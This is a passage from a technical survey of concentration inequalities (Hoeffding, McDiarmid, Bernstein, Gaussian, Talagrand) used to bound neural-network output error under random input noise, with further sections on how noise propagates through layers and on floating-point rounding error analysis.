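*Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023) uses both the standard McDiarmid's inequality and a Bernstein-type version. The Bernstein-type version replaces the squared ranges with the variance each coordinate contributes, given the coordinates before it.

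If the sensitivities are known, a short calculation gives an explicit bound. Given the earlier coordinates, the expected output changes by at most $s_k$ per unit change in $\eta_k$, so the variance of $D_k$ is at most $s_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta_k)$. For mean-zero noise, $|D_k|$ is also at most $\varepsilon s_k$. Bernstein's derivation needs only these two facts, so the earlier formula carries over with

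$$V = \sum_i s_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta_i), \qquad M = \varepsilon \max_i s_i.$$

If each of a network's 784 sensitivities is at most 0.01, this gives the same values as for the linear output, 0.072 for uniform noise and 0.015 for 1% corruption.

This version gives a smaller bound when the noise is usually small, but it still uses the largest sensitivities. A bound based on the output's conditional variances could be smaller if inputs rarely fall in steep regions, but those variances are hard to compute for a network. According to *Gaussian martingale inequality applies to random functions and maxima of empirical processes* (2017), one such bound is better than McDiarmid's for moderate deviations and worse for large ones.

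*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) derives a variant of McDiarmid's inequality that allows the limits on the sensitivities to fail with small probability. This probability adds to the failure probability of the error bound, and the mean needs a correction. Using the variant as a guarantee requires a proven upper bound on the probability that the limits fail.

### Using only a Euclidean Lipschitz constant

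Sometimes only a Lipschitz constant $K$ for Euclidean distance is available, for instance from the product of the layers' spectral norms. The corners of the box lie $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ from its centre, so the worst-case bound is $K\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, or $28K\varepsilon$ for 784 inputs. McDiarmid's inequality gives a larger threshold, 4.29 times the worst-case bound at $\delta = 10^{-4}$, because each coordinate's sensitivity could be as large as $K$.

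A stronger result is available for normally distributed variables. Let $G$ be a vector of independent standard normal variables, and let $F$ be a function with Euclidean Lipschitz constant $L$. The Gaussian concentration inequality, which Fresen (2018), in *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part I*, adapts to variables with heavier tails, is

$$\Pr\big(F(G) - \mathbb{E}[F(G)] \ge t\big) \;\le\; e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

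The number of variables does not appear in the bound. To apply it to uniform noise, write each noise coordinate as a smooth function of a normal variable:

$$\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\big(2\Phi(G_i) - 1\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. Since $\Phi(G_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\eta_i$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The slope of this function is largest at $G_i = 0$, where it equals

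$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\varepsilon.$$

Each noise coordinate depends on a different normal variable, so the conversion from $G$ to $\eta$ multiplies Euclidean distances by at most this factor. As a function of $G$, the network's output therefore has Lipschitz constant $L = K\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ gives

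$$T = L\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)} = K\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{\pi}\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the threshold is about $3.4K\varepsilon$, compared with $28K\varepsilon$ in the worst case. For the linear output, $K$ is 0.28 and the threshold is 0.096, which is between Bernstein's 0.072 and Hoeffding's 0.120.

The method also works for other noise that can be written as a function of a normal variable, provided the function's slope is bounded. For triangular noise, which is most likely near zero, the largest slope is about $0.45\varepsilon$ and the threshold is $1.9K\varepsilon$.

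### Random-sign noise and the distance to a set

Random-sign noise takes only the values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so any function that produces it from a normal variable must jump between them and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The derivation therefore fails, and a well-known counterexample shows that the result fails too.

Let $A$ be the set of random-sign noise vectors in which at least as many pixels move down as up. Let the output be the Euclidean distance from $\eta$ to the nearest vector in $A$. A distance to a set always has Lipschitz constant 1. Suppose that 420 of the 784 pixels move up and 364 move down. Reaching $A$ requires reversing 28 pixels, each by $2\varepsilon$, so the distance is

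$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{28} \approx 10.6\,\varepsilon.$$

In general, if $S$ more pixels move up than down, the distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{2S}$. Typically $S$ is of order $\sqrt{n}$, so the distance fluctuates by order $n^{1/4}$. *Subgaussian Concentration* (2018) states the general result that, for large enough $n$, some functions exceed their mean by a constant times $n^{1/4}$ with probability at least 1/4.

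With 784 inputs, the distance is zero in about half of all draws and averages about $3.1\varepsilon$. It exceeds $6.5\varepsilon$ in about 23% of draws, whereas under the formula for uniform noise it would do so in at most one draw in 10,000.

A weaker bound does hold for random-sign noise, and for any other independent noise within the radius. It uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of coordinates in which two vectors differ. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, treats the condition in McDiarmid's inequality as a Lipschitz condition for this distance. The argument has three steps:

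1. Let $B$ be the set of noise vectors for which the output is at or below its median. It has probability at least one half.
2. The Hamming distance from $\eta$ to $B$ changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. McDiarmid's inequality with $c_i = 1$ therefore shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, this distance is at most $\sqrt{n/2}\,\big(\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\big)$, or about 77 coordinates.
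3. Changing 77 coordinates by at most $2\varepsilon$ each moves the vector by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{77}$. The output therefore exceeds its median by at most $17.5K\varepsilon$.

This bound grows as $n^{1/4}$, like the fluctuations in the counterexample. No bound that uses only $K$ and covers all independent noise can grow more slowly.

### What convexity adds

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For convex functions, Talagrand proved a bound that does not grow with the number of inputs. Cook (2012), in *Notes on Talagrand's inequalities*, states it for a convex function $F$ with Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1 and independent inputs $X_i$ between 0 and 1, with any distributions:

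$$\Pr\big(|F(X) - \text{median}| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 4e^{-t^2/4}.$$

Rescaling to an interval of length $2\varepsilon$ and a constant $K$ gives a threshold of

$$4K\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)},$$

or $13.0K\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-4}$. The one-sided version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Consequences of Talagrand's convex-hull distance inequality* lowers this to $12.6K\varepsilon$.

The counterexample shows why convexity helps. The distance to $A$ is large because every vector in $A$ is a corner of the box. If a convex function is at most $m$ on $A$, it is also at most $m$ at every weighted average of vectors in $A$. From a corner with 420 pixels raised and 364 lowered, the nearest such average is $2.7\varepsilon$ away, compared with $10.6\varepsilon$ for the nearest vector in $A$, because each of the 420 raised pixels needs to move only slightly.

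*Remarks on Talagrand's deviation inequality for Rademacher functions*, by Johnson and Schechtman, extends the result from fair coin tosses to general distributions and gives a version for deviations from the mean. With the paper's constants, the threshold for the mean is $38K\varepsilon$, which exceeds the worst case unless the network has more than about 1,400 inputs.

The table compares the upward thresholds for 784 inputs and $\delta = 10^{-4}$.

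| Independent noise within the radius | Condition on the output | Threshold | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Lipschitz constant $K$ | $3.4K\varepsilon$ | Mean |
| Any distribution | Lipschitz constant $K$, convex | $12.6K\varepsilon$ | Median |
| Any distribution | Lipschitz constant $K$ | $17.5K\varepsilon$ | Median |
| Worst case | Lipschitz constant $K$ | $28K\varepsilon$ | Clean output |

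The certificate is simpler when the margin is convex. A convex margin never lies below its tangent plane at the clean input, so it can fall by no more than the plane does. Because the plane is linear, Hoeffding's inequality limits its fall, with high probability, to $4.29\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient at the clean input for any independent mean-zero noise. This is a rare case where the sensitivities at a single point are enough for a guarantee.

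Most trained networks are not convex. A ReLU network is convex if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, but ordinary training does not produce such weights. A margin need not be convex even if both scores are, because it is the difference between them.

### The mean shift

The bounds on the distance from the mean limit only part of the output error, which splits into two terms:

$$\Delta(\eta) = \underbrace{f(x+\eta) - \mu}_{\text{fluctuation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu - f(x)}_{\text{mean shift}}.$$

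Mean-zero noise can cause a mean shift in the output of a nonlinear network, although it causes none when the output is linear.

Consider a ReLU whose clean input is exactly zero, at the kink of its graph. Upward noise raises the output, but downward noise leaves it at zero, so the two do not cancel. Under uniform noise, the average output is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} \frac{y}{2\varepsilon}\, dy = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

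Under random-sign noise the shift is $\varepsilon/2$. If the clean input is $u$ instead of zero, with $|u| \le \varepsilon$, the shift under uniform noise is $(\varepsilon - |u|)^2/(4\varepsilon)$. The shift is zero when $|u| = \varepsilon$, because the noise can then no longer push the input across the ReLU's kink.

Such shifts can accumulate over many units. Suppose that each of the 784 pixels feeds its own ReLU, that every ReLU is at its kink, and that the output is the sum of the ReLUs multiplied by 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and uniform noise, the mean shift is

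$$784 \times 0.01 \times 0.025 = 0.196.$$

The standard deviation of the output is 0.009. No sensitivity exceeds 0.01, so McDiarmid's threshold for the output's deviation from its mean is at most 0.120. This threshold does not bound the output error, which stays below 0.120 in fewer than one draw in two million.

With four times as many units, the mean shift would be four times as large and the standard deviation only twice as large. The shifts cancel if half of the ReLUs have output weights of 0.01 and the other half −0.01, but a general bound must also hold for networks in which they don't cancel.

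### Bounding the mean shift

If only $K$ is known, the average length of the noise vector limits the shift:

$$|\mu - f(x)| \;\le\; K\,\mathbb{E}\|\eta\|_2 \;\le\; K\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\eta_i)}.$$

For uniform noise this is $K\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$, or $16.2K\varepsilon$ with 784 inputs. Adding the fluctuation of $3.4K\varepsilon$ gives a bound of $19.6K\varepsilon$ on the output error, only 30% below the worst case of $28K\varepsilon$. Comparing the fluctuation alone with the worst case therefore greatly overstates the gain.

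A Lipschitz constant alone cannot give a much better result. For example, the length of the noise vector is a function with $K = 1$ that is zero at the clean input. Under uniform noise it averages $16.2\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of about $0.26\varepsilon$, so nearly every draw produces an error close to $16\varepsilon$.

Knowing how much the slopes vary can give a tighter bound. Suppose the slope in direction $i$ stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$ throughout the box, and add the noise one coordinate at a time. A positive $\eta_i$ raises the output by at most $u_i\eta_i$, and a negative one changes it by at most $l_i\eta_i$. Because $\eta_i$ has mean zero, its positive and negative parts both have average size $\mathbb{E}|\eta_i|/2$. Adding the contributions, and repeating the argument for downward shifts, gives

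$$|\mu - f(x)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)\,\mathbb{E}|\eta_i|.$$

Under uniform noise, the right-hand side is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\sum_i(u_i - l_i)$. The bound is zero for a linear function and exactly 0.196 for the 784 separate ReLUs. It can be loose when the slopes depend on several inputs. In the two-input network with a radius of 2, it limits the shift to 24, but the actual shift is −5.3, since the output averages about 0.7 and the clean output is 6.

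For smooth activation functions, a Taylor expansion gives a similar bound. If the second derivative in direction $i$ never exceeds $\kappa_i$ in absolute value, the mean shift is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta_i),$$

or $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\sum_i\kappa_i$ for uniform noise. Halving the radius reduces this limit by at least a factor of four. Grandvalet et al., in *Noise Injection*, study the related practice of replacing the average training cost under input noise with a Taylor approximation. They show, for Gaussian noise, that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so for ReLU networks the bound based on slope ranges is the relevant one.

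One can also estimate the mean by running the network on randomly sampled noise. If the sensitivities are known, McDiarmid's inequality gives a threshold for the average of $N$ independent runs that is $\sqrt{N}$ times smaller than for a single run. With 10,000 runs, the threshold falls from 0.120 to 0.0012. Adding 0.0012 to the estimated mean gives an upper limit on the true mean with 99.99% sampling confidence. Only the mean needs sampling, because McDiarmid's inequality still gives the tail bound.

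For a classifier, the simplest approach is to compare the mean margin directly with the threshold $T$. If the mean margin against a rival exceeds $T$, the rival wins with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the clean margin is. An upward mean shift therefore strengthens the certificate.

### Couellan's estimate from training points

Instead of computing valid sensitivities or Lipschitz constants over the whole noise region, one can estimate them from data.

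Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, started from the worst-case bound, which multiplies the layers' norms. He trained small networks on Boston house prices and added uniform noise to the test inputs. Penalizing the product of the norms gave lower errors at every noise level than penalizing each layer separately or using no penalty. However, the product was 12.3 for the network trained with the product penalty and 10.0 for the network trained without a penalty, so the network with the larger worst-case bound performed better under random noise. The experiment measured errors against the correct prices, so its results also reflect differences in accuracy without noise. The noise was never negative, so it also shifted the inputs upward on average.

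For random input noise, Couellan's *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2021) bounds the probability that the output moves away from its nominal value by more than a given threshold. The method combines Chernoff's method with estimates of how much the network's output varies locally, computed at the training points. Couellan also turns the resulting condition into a training penalty to make the output vary less near the data. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, covers dense networks and tests them on three regression datasets. The 2021 paper extends the method to feed-forward networks in general, including convolutional ones. Couellan reports in both papers that the method estimates the observed robustness very well.

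That agreement supports the method as an estimate but does not make it a guarantee. A guarantee requires a limit on the variation that holds throughout the noise region, but the largest value found at a finite set of points may be below the true maximum. The network may also be steeper around a new input than around any training point.

An estimate based only on the slopes at data points can miss the effect of noise. In the example with 784 ReLUs, suppose the clean input of every ReLU is −0.01 instead of zero. All slopes at that point are zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, but uniform noise of radius 0.1 raises the output by about 0.16 on average. Measuring differences over a wider neighbourhood would reveal the problem here, but a finite number of measurements cannot rule out a steeper region elsewhere.

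Tests on datasets also cannot directly confirm very small failure probabilities. A test with 10,000 draws will probably show no failures whether the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$.

In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi accept that Couellan's bounds can be applied to deep networks, but object that limiting how far the output moves does not immediately give a meaningful certificate of robustness. For a classifier, the bounds would have to apply to the margins.

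*CC-Cert* (2021) also combines Chernoff's method with estimation, but draws its samples by applying random transformations to the input under test. For each one, it records the largest change $Z$ in any class score. If $Z$ is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, the prediction cannot change. The method estimates the average of $e^{\lambda Z}$ from the samples and uses it in Chernoff's bound. Because $Z$ measures the change from the clean output, the estimate includes any mean shift.

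The uncertain quantity here is the average of the exponential. A few rare, large changes can dominate it, and a sample that misses them gives a bound that is too small. *CC-Cert* therefore assumes that the exponential has a positively skewed distribution and a standard deviation comparable to its mean. Samples alone cannot establish that assumption for an arbitrary network.

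## How noise grows through the layers

PROVEN's gain from accepting rare failures shrinks as networks get deeper, and a product of Lipschitz constants can grow with every layer. Tracking the noise layer by layer helps explain both. At each unit, we can track either the range of possible error or its variance, and these grow at very different rates.

### Three random layers

Take a network with 100 inputs and three linear layers of 100 units each, without ReLUs. Each weight is independently 1/10 or −1/10 with equal probability. The noise on each input is independent and uniform on $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

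The error of a first-layer unit is a sum of 100 terms, each at most $\varepsilon/10$ in size, so it can reach $10\varepsilon$. Its variance is $100 \times (1/10)^2 = 1$ times the variance of the noise in a single input. One layer therefore multiplies the range of the error by 10 and leaves its standard deviation unchanged.

Interval arithmetic repeats the first calculation at every layer, which gives $100\varepsilon$ after two layers and $1{,}000\varepsilon$ after three. No noise within the radius produces an error close to that large. The three layers together form a single linear map, whose weights are the entries of the matrix product $W_3W_2W_1$. Each entry is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its average size is about 0.08. The absolute values of the 100 entries in a row add up to about 8, so the noise can change an output by at most about $8\varepsilon$.

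| After layer | Interval arithmetic | True worst case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ | $0.58\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | $100\varepsilon$ | about $8\varepsilon$ | about $0.58\varepsilon$ |
| 3 | $1{,}000\varepsilon$ | about $8\varepsilon$ | about $0.58\varepsilon$ |

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formulas for linear networks. For output $i$ of three layers, they are

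$$\text{true worst case: } \varepsilon \sum_j \big|(W_3W_2W_1)_{ij}\big|, \qquad \text{interval arithmetic: } \varepsilon \sum_j \big(|W_3|\,|W_2|\,|W_1|\big)_{ij}.$$

Interval arithmetic takes absolute values before it multiplies, so terms with opposite signs cannot cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that, at random initialisation, the ratio of the exact bound to the interval bound falls with width and falls exponentially with depth. The two bounds are equal only under strict conditions on the signs of the weights. For two layers of width $d$ without zero weights, equality leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix free to choose, which is 199 of 10,000 for $d = 100$. Training a network against interval bounds pushes it towards such sign patterns, which helps to explain why networks that are easy to verify lose accuracy.

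Interval bounds overestimate the range even when the layers don't stretch their inputs. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies random layers that only rotate or reflect, and so preserve Euclidean length. The true range then stays near $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times the radius, again about 8 times for $n = 100$, while the interval bound grows by that factor with each layer, reaching about 500 times the radius after three layers.

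Each row of the combined map has a Euclidean length of about 1, so Hoeffding's bound at $\delta = 10^{-4}$ is about $4.3\varepsilon$. Most of the improvement on $1{,}000\varepsilon$ comes from keeping track of the signs, which lowers the bound to $8\varepsilon$ for any noise within the radius. Independence of the noise lowers it only by a further factor of about two.

### Why independent noise becomes correlated

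Hoeffding's inequality does not apply at later layers with the previous layer's errors as the noise, because those errors are not independent. All 100 units of the first layer receive the same 100 noisy inputs, so an unusual draw of one input affects every unit.

In the random network, the correlation between the errors of two first-layer units is the sum of the products of their weights, typically about 0.1 in size. The second layer's signs are unrelated to the first layer's, so the effects of these correlations mostly cancel and the standard deviation barely changes. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the effects may not cancel in a trained network. In the extreme case, all first-layer units have identical weights and every second-layer weight is +1/10. The first-layer errors are then identical, and the second layer multiplies them by 10. Treating the first-layer errors as independent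 would leave the standard deviation unchanged and give a bound ten times too small.

One remedy is to record the covariance of every pair of units as well as the variances. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) shows in a small example that the full covariance matrix is necessary after one layer even when the inputs are independent. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the size of the matrix grows with the square of the width.

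For linear layers, the covariances give the exact variance of the output, but they do not show that the errors are independent. Suppose two inputs have random-sign noise of $\pm\varepsilon$, and two units compute their sum and their difference. The units' errors are uncorrelated but dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is $\pm 2\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence, so knowing the covariances is not enough to apply it. The variance alone is enough only for Chebyshev's inequality, which is much looser.

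Nonlinear layers add another difficulty, because the covariance after a ReLU depends on the whole distribution before it. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) assumes that the input to each nonlinearity is normally distributed, which the central limit theorem loosely justifies for wide layers. The approximation errors accumulate, and according to *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), one established method of this kind distorts the output distribution significantly after five layers. The computation that method requires grows with the cube of the layer width if it keeps all covariances, and linearly if it ignores them.

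Variance propagation can therefore estimate typical errors well, but it does not give a guarantee for a nonlinear network. Linear relaxation avoids the problem of shared noise by tracing every error back to the original inputs, where the noise is still independent.

### Noise that enters inside the network

Noise can also arise within the layers. Suppose each unit in the random network adds its own independent error of at most $r$. Errors from the third layer reach the output unchanged, those from the second pass through one more layer, and those from the first pass through two. Interval arithmetic bounds the total output error by $r + 10r + 100r = 111r$. The true worst case is about $r + 10r + 8r = 19r$, and the standard deviation of the output error is only about $\sqrt{3}$ times that of a single unit's error.

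*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar contrast for hardware in which units fail at random and output zero. A worst-case bound from the product of spectral norms grows exponentially with depth. But if failures are rare and neighbouring units in a wide layer compute similar functions, the variance of the output error falls in proportion to 1/width. The similarity matters because it spreads the computation over many units. The proof also assumes a smooth network, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that its Taylor approximation fails for ReLUs.

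### Rounding errors in a network

Rounding error is the best-measured case of bounded noise inside a network. A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every addition and multiplication introduces a small error. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, derive both worst-case and probabilistic bounds for its effect. They start from the standard model of an arithmetic operation $\circ$:

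$$\text{computed}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

In this model, $\delta$ is the relative rounding error of one operation, not a failure probability, and $u$ is the rounding unit. For rounding to the nearest available number, $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision (32 bits) and 0.0005 in half precision (16 bits). Like the noise radius, $u$ bounds the size of an error, but the error is relative.

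To compute a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products one by one. Each term passes through at most $n$ roundings, so its final value contains at most $n$ factors:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 + \delta_k) = 1 + \theta_n, \qquad |\theta_n| \le \frac{nu}{1 - nu} \quad \text{if } nu < 1.$$

For small $nu$, the bound is close to $nu$. With 784 inputs it is about 0.00005 in single precision and 0.62 in half precision.

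If we treat the factor $1 + \theta_n$ as a change to the weight, the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. The backward error is the smallest relative change that produces this output. The relative output error is at most approximately the backward error times the condition number, which measures how strongly relative changes in the weights and input affect the output.

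Activation functions add a term. Suppose the computer evaluates $\varphi(z)$ with a relative error of at most $\ell u$. The condition number of the activation function is

$$\kappa = \left|\frac{z\,\varphi'(z)}{\varphi(z)}\right|,$$

the relative change in its output per relative change in its input. If $\kappa$ is small, it takes a large change in $z$ to explain a small error in $\varphi(z)$, so the backward error bound contains $\ell u/\kappa$. This happens for the function tanh when its output is almost 1 or −1.

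### The martingale step

The worst case $nu$ requires all the errors to have the same sign and their largest size. To obtain a smaller bound, Beuzeville and colleagues assume that each rounding error has mean zero given all the earlier ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{k+1} \mid \delta_1, \dots, \delta_k] = 0.$$

This condition is weaker than independence, since the size of an error may still depend on earlier errors. The running totals $E_k = \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_k$ then form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given its history, equals its current value. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality also used a martingale, formed by revealing the input noise one coordinate at a time.

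The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to martingales. If step $k$ changes the total by at most $c_k$, then for every $\lambda > 0$

$$\Pr\Big(|E_n - E_0| \ge \lambda \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k c_k^2}\Big) \le 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

Here $E_0 = 0$ and every $c_k$ is $u$, so the sum of the errors stays below $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$.

The weights contain a product of factors and not a sum of errors, but logarithms connect the two. The logarithm of $1 + \delta_k$ differs from $\delta_k$ by at most $u^2/(1-u)$, so with the same probability

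$$|\theta_n| \le \exp\!\Big(\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\Big) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u.$$

The change from $nu$ to $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$ parallels the change from the worst case to Hoeffding's bound for a linear output with equal weights.

Beuzeville and colleagues derive four bounds on the relative change in a layer's weights. The table gives their leading terms.

| Bound | Assumption about the errors | Leading term |
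|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Limited size only | $(n + \ell/\kappa)\,u$ |
| Mixed | Mean zero in the sums, limited size in the activations | $(\lambda\sqrt{n} + \ell/\kappa)\,u$ |
| Probabilistic | Mean zero in both | $\lambda\sqrt{n + \ell^2/\kappa^2}\;u$ |
| Constant | As for the mixed bound, with random mean-zero weights | $(c + \ell/\kappa)\,u$ |

The constant bound does not grow with the layer width. Its derivation assumes that the weights and inputs are independent random draws and that the weights average zero, so the terms of each sum also tend to cancel. For normally distributed weights, Beuzeville and colleagues estimate $c$ at about $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$.

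### Which bound followed the measured errors

Beuzeville and colleagues ran networks in single precision and used double precision for the reference values. Finding the exact backward error is a hard optimisation problem, so they computed a first-order approximation. They repeated each experiment ten times and plotted the average and largest errors next to the bounds, with $\lambda = 1$.

The first experiments used untrained networks with one tanh layer of varying width. When the weights and inputs were all positive, drawn uniformly between 0 and $1/\sqrt{n}$, the probabilistic bound followed the measured error almost exactly. When they came from a normal distribution with mean zero, the $\sqrt{n}$ bounds were too loose, and the constant bound better matched how the error changed with width. The worst-case bound was well above the probabilistic ones in both cases.

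Beuzeville and colleagues next trained two networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, and measured the errors on ten test images during training. Both networks reached about 90% accuracy. The probabilistic bound again matched the general behaviour of the errors but stayed rather pessimistic, while the constant bound was much closer. The trained networks' weights were roughly normally distributed with mean zero, which is the case the constant bound describes.

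One network was fully connected and the other began with convolutional layers. The convolutional network's backward error was about ten times smaller, but its condition number was about ten times larger, and the two networks had output errors of the same order of magnitude. A small backward error alone therefore does not show that the output is accurate.

### What the plotted bounds guarantee

The agreement between the probabilistic bound and the measurements is evidence that errors grow like $\sqrt{n}$. It does not make the plotted line a guarantee. At $\lambda = 1$, the stated probability for a single product of rounding factors is

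$$1 - 2e^{-1/2} \approx -0.21,$$

which is below zero and therefore promises nothing. The value $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to one standard deviation of the sum if every rounding error had the largest variance its range allows. For uniform rounding errors, a long sum would exceed that level about 8% of the time. The measured backward error can still stay below it, partly because it is the smallest change in the weights that explains the output.

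The theorem also has to cover every weight. The fully connected network has layers of 784 × 500, 500 × 500, 500 × 500 and 500 × 10 weights, or 897,000 in total. Adding the failure probabilities of all these weights gives an overall failure probability of at most

$$897{,}000 \times 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

For this to be 0.01, $\lambda$ must be about 6.2. The table shows the effect on the first layer, leaving out the activation term.

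| Bound for $n = 784$ | Size | Guaranteed probability for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $784u$ | 100% |
| Probabilistic, $\lambda = 6.2$ | $173u$ | 99% |
| Probabilistic, $\lambda = 1$, as plotted | $28u$ | None |

The guaranteed gain is therefore about 4.5 times and not 28 times. In the layers with 500 inputs it is 3.6 times.

The constant bound has another weakness as a guarantee. The estimate of $c$ assumes that normally distributed weights stay within two standard deviations of the mean "with very high probability", but about 4.6% of normal values lie outside that range, which would be more than 11,000 weights in a layer of 250,000.

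Smooth activation functions can also make all four bounds useless. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026) gives the example of GELU, which many language models use. At an input of about −0.752, GELU's slope is zero and its value is −0.170, so its condition number is zero and $\ell/\kappa$ grows without limit nearby. GELU is not constant, which makes it a counterexample to Beuzeville and colleagues' argument that a condition number of zero should cause no problem because the function would then be constant.

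### When rounding errors do not average zero

The probabilities in these theorems refer to a model of the errors. Ordinary rounding to the nearest number is deterministic, so repeating a sum in the same order gives the same error. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, so that the average result is exact. This makes the martingale assumption true, but it doubles the largest possible error per operation.

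Under ordinary rounding, the assumption that rounding errors have mean zero can fail. In *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Bhola and Duraisamy (2024) repeatedly added random numbers between 0 and 1 in half precision. Once the total was large compared with the next number, the rounding errors were negative on average. In their tests on long sums of products of positive numbers, the bounds that assume mean zero eventually fell below the measured errors. A persistent bias can make errors grow almost in proportion to $n$.

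Bhola and Duraisamy also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. For errors uniform within $\pm u$, the bound still grows as $\sqrt{n}$ but has a smaller constant. In tests that multiplied 701 matrices from practical applications by vectors, both probabilistic bounds were nearly ten times smaller than the worst-case bound for a wide range of matrices. Using the variance improved the probabilistic bounds only marginally.

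Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro compared ordinary and stochastic rounding in DistilGPT-2, a small language model whose longest sums have 3,072 terms. The worst-case coefficient for ordinary rounding is about 1,537 times the relative spacing between neighbouring numbers, and the 95% coefficient for stochastic rounding is 248 times that spacing. These figures apply at high precision and bound the length of the error vector for a whole layer.

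The 95% bound comes from a Chebyshev-type inequality for the vector's length, which avoids dividing the failure probability among the 768 outputs. But like any Chebyshev bound, it grows quickly as the failure probability falls, and when that probability is below about 0.13%, the bound exceeds the worst case for ordinary rounding.

Stochastic rounding also harmed the model's predictions less when the layers that contain the long sums kept only six significant binary digits. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose by 15% with stochastic rounding and by 121% with ordinary rounding. Ordinary rounding did better in the final layer, which computes the scores for each possible next word. Stochastic rounding added random differences between those scores, and its lack of bias did not compensate for the extra variance.

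### Rounding errors in deep networks

*LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for a whole network grow exponentially with depth. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to carry such bounds through a deep network, so they compute a separate bound for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. With $\lambda = 4$, their probabilistic bound holds with probability at least 99.93% for each sum, not for the network as a whole.

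They compared these bounds with how much results differed across four types of graphics processor. For Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, most differences were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, while most theoretical bounds were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the differences and bounds were both around $10^{-5}$. The average difference stayed nearly flat from the first operations to the last in both models and in BERT-large, another language model.

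This is far from the exponential growth that the worst-case bounds allow, but the evidence about rounding error is indirect. The comparison measures disagreement between processors, so it would not show an error that all four make in the same direction.

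## What a smaller failure probability costs

Most of the thresholds so far use a failure probability of $δ = 10^{-4}$. That may be too high for a network that processes thousands of inputs an hour. A smaller δ requires a larger threshold, but the threshold grows slowly because the tail bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm.

### Thresholds for the running example

The table gives one-sided thresholds for the linear output with 784 inputs. Hoeffding's bound covers any independent mean-zero noise within the radius, and the other two columns assume uniform noise. The worst case is 0.784.

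| Failure probability δ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.16 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.120 | 0.072 | 1.6 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.147 | 0.090 | 16 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.180 | 0.111 | 511 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.208 | 0.129 | 16,166 |

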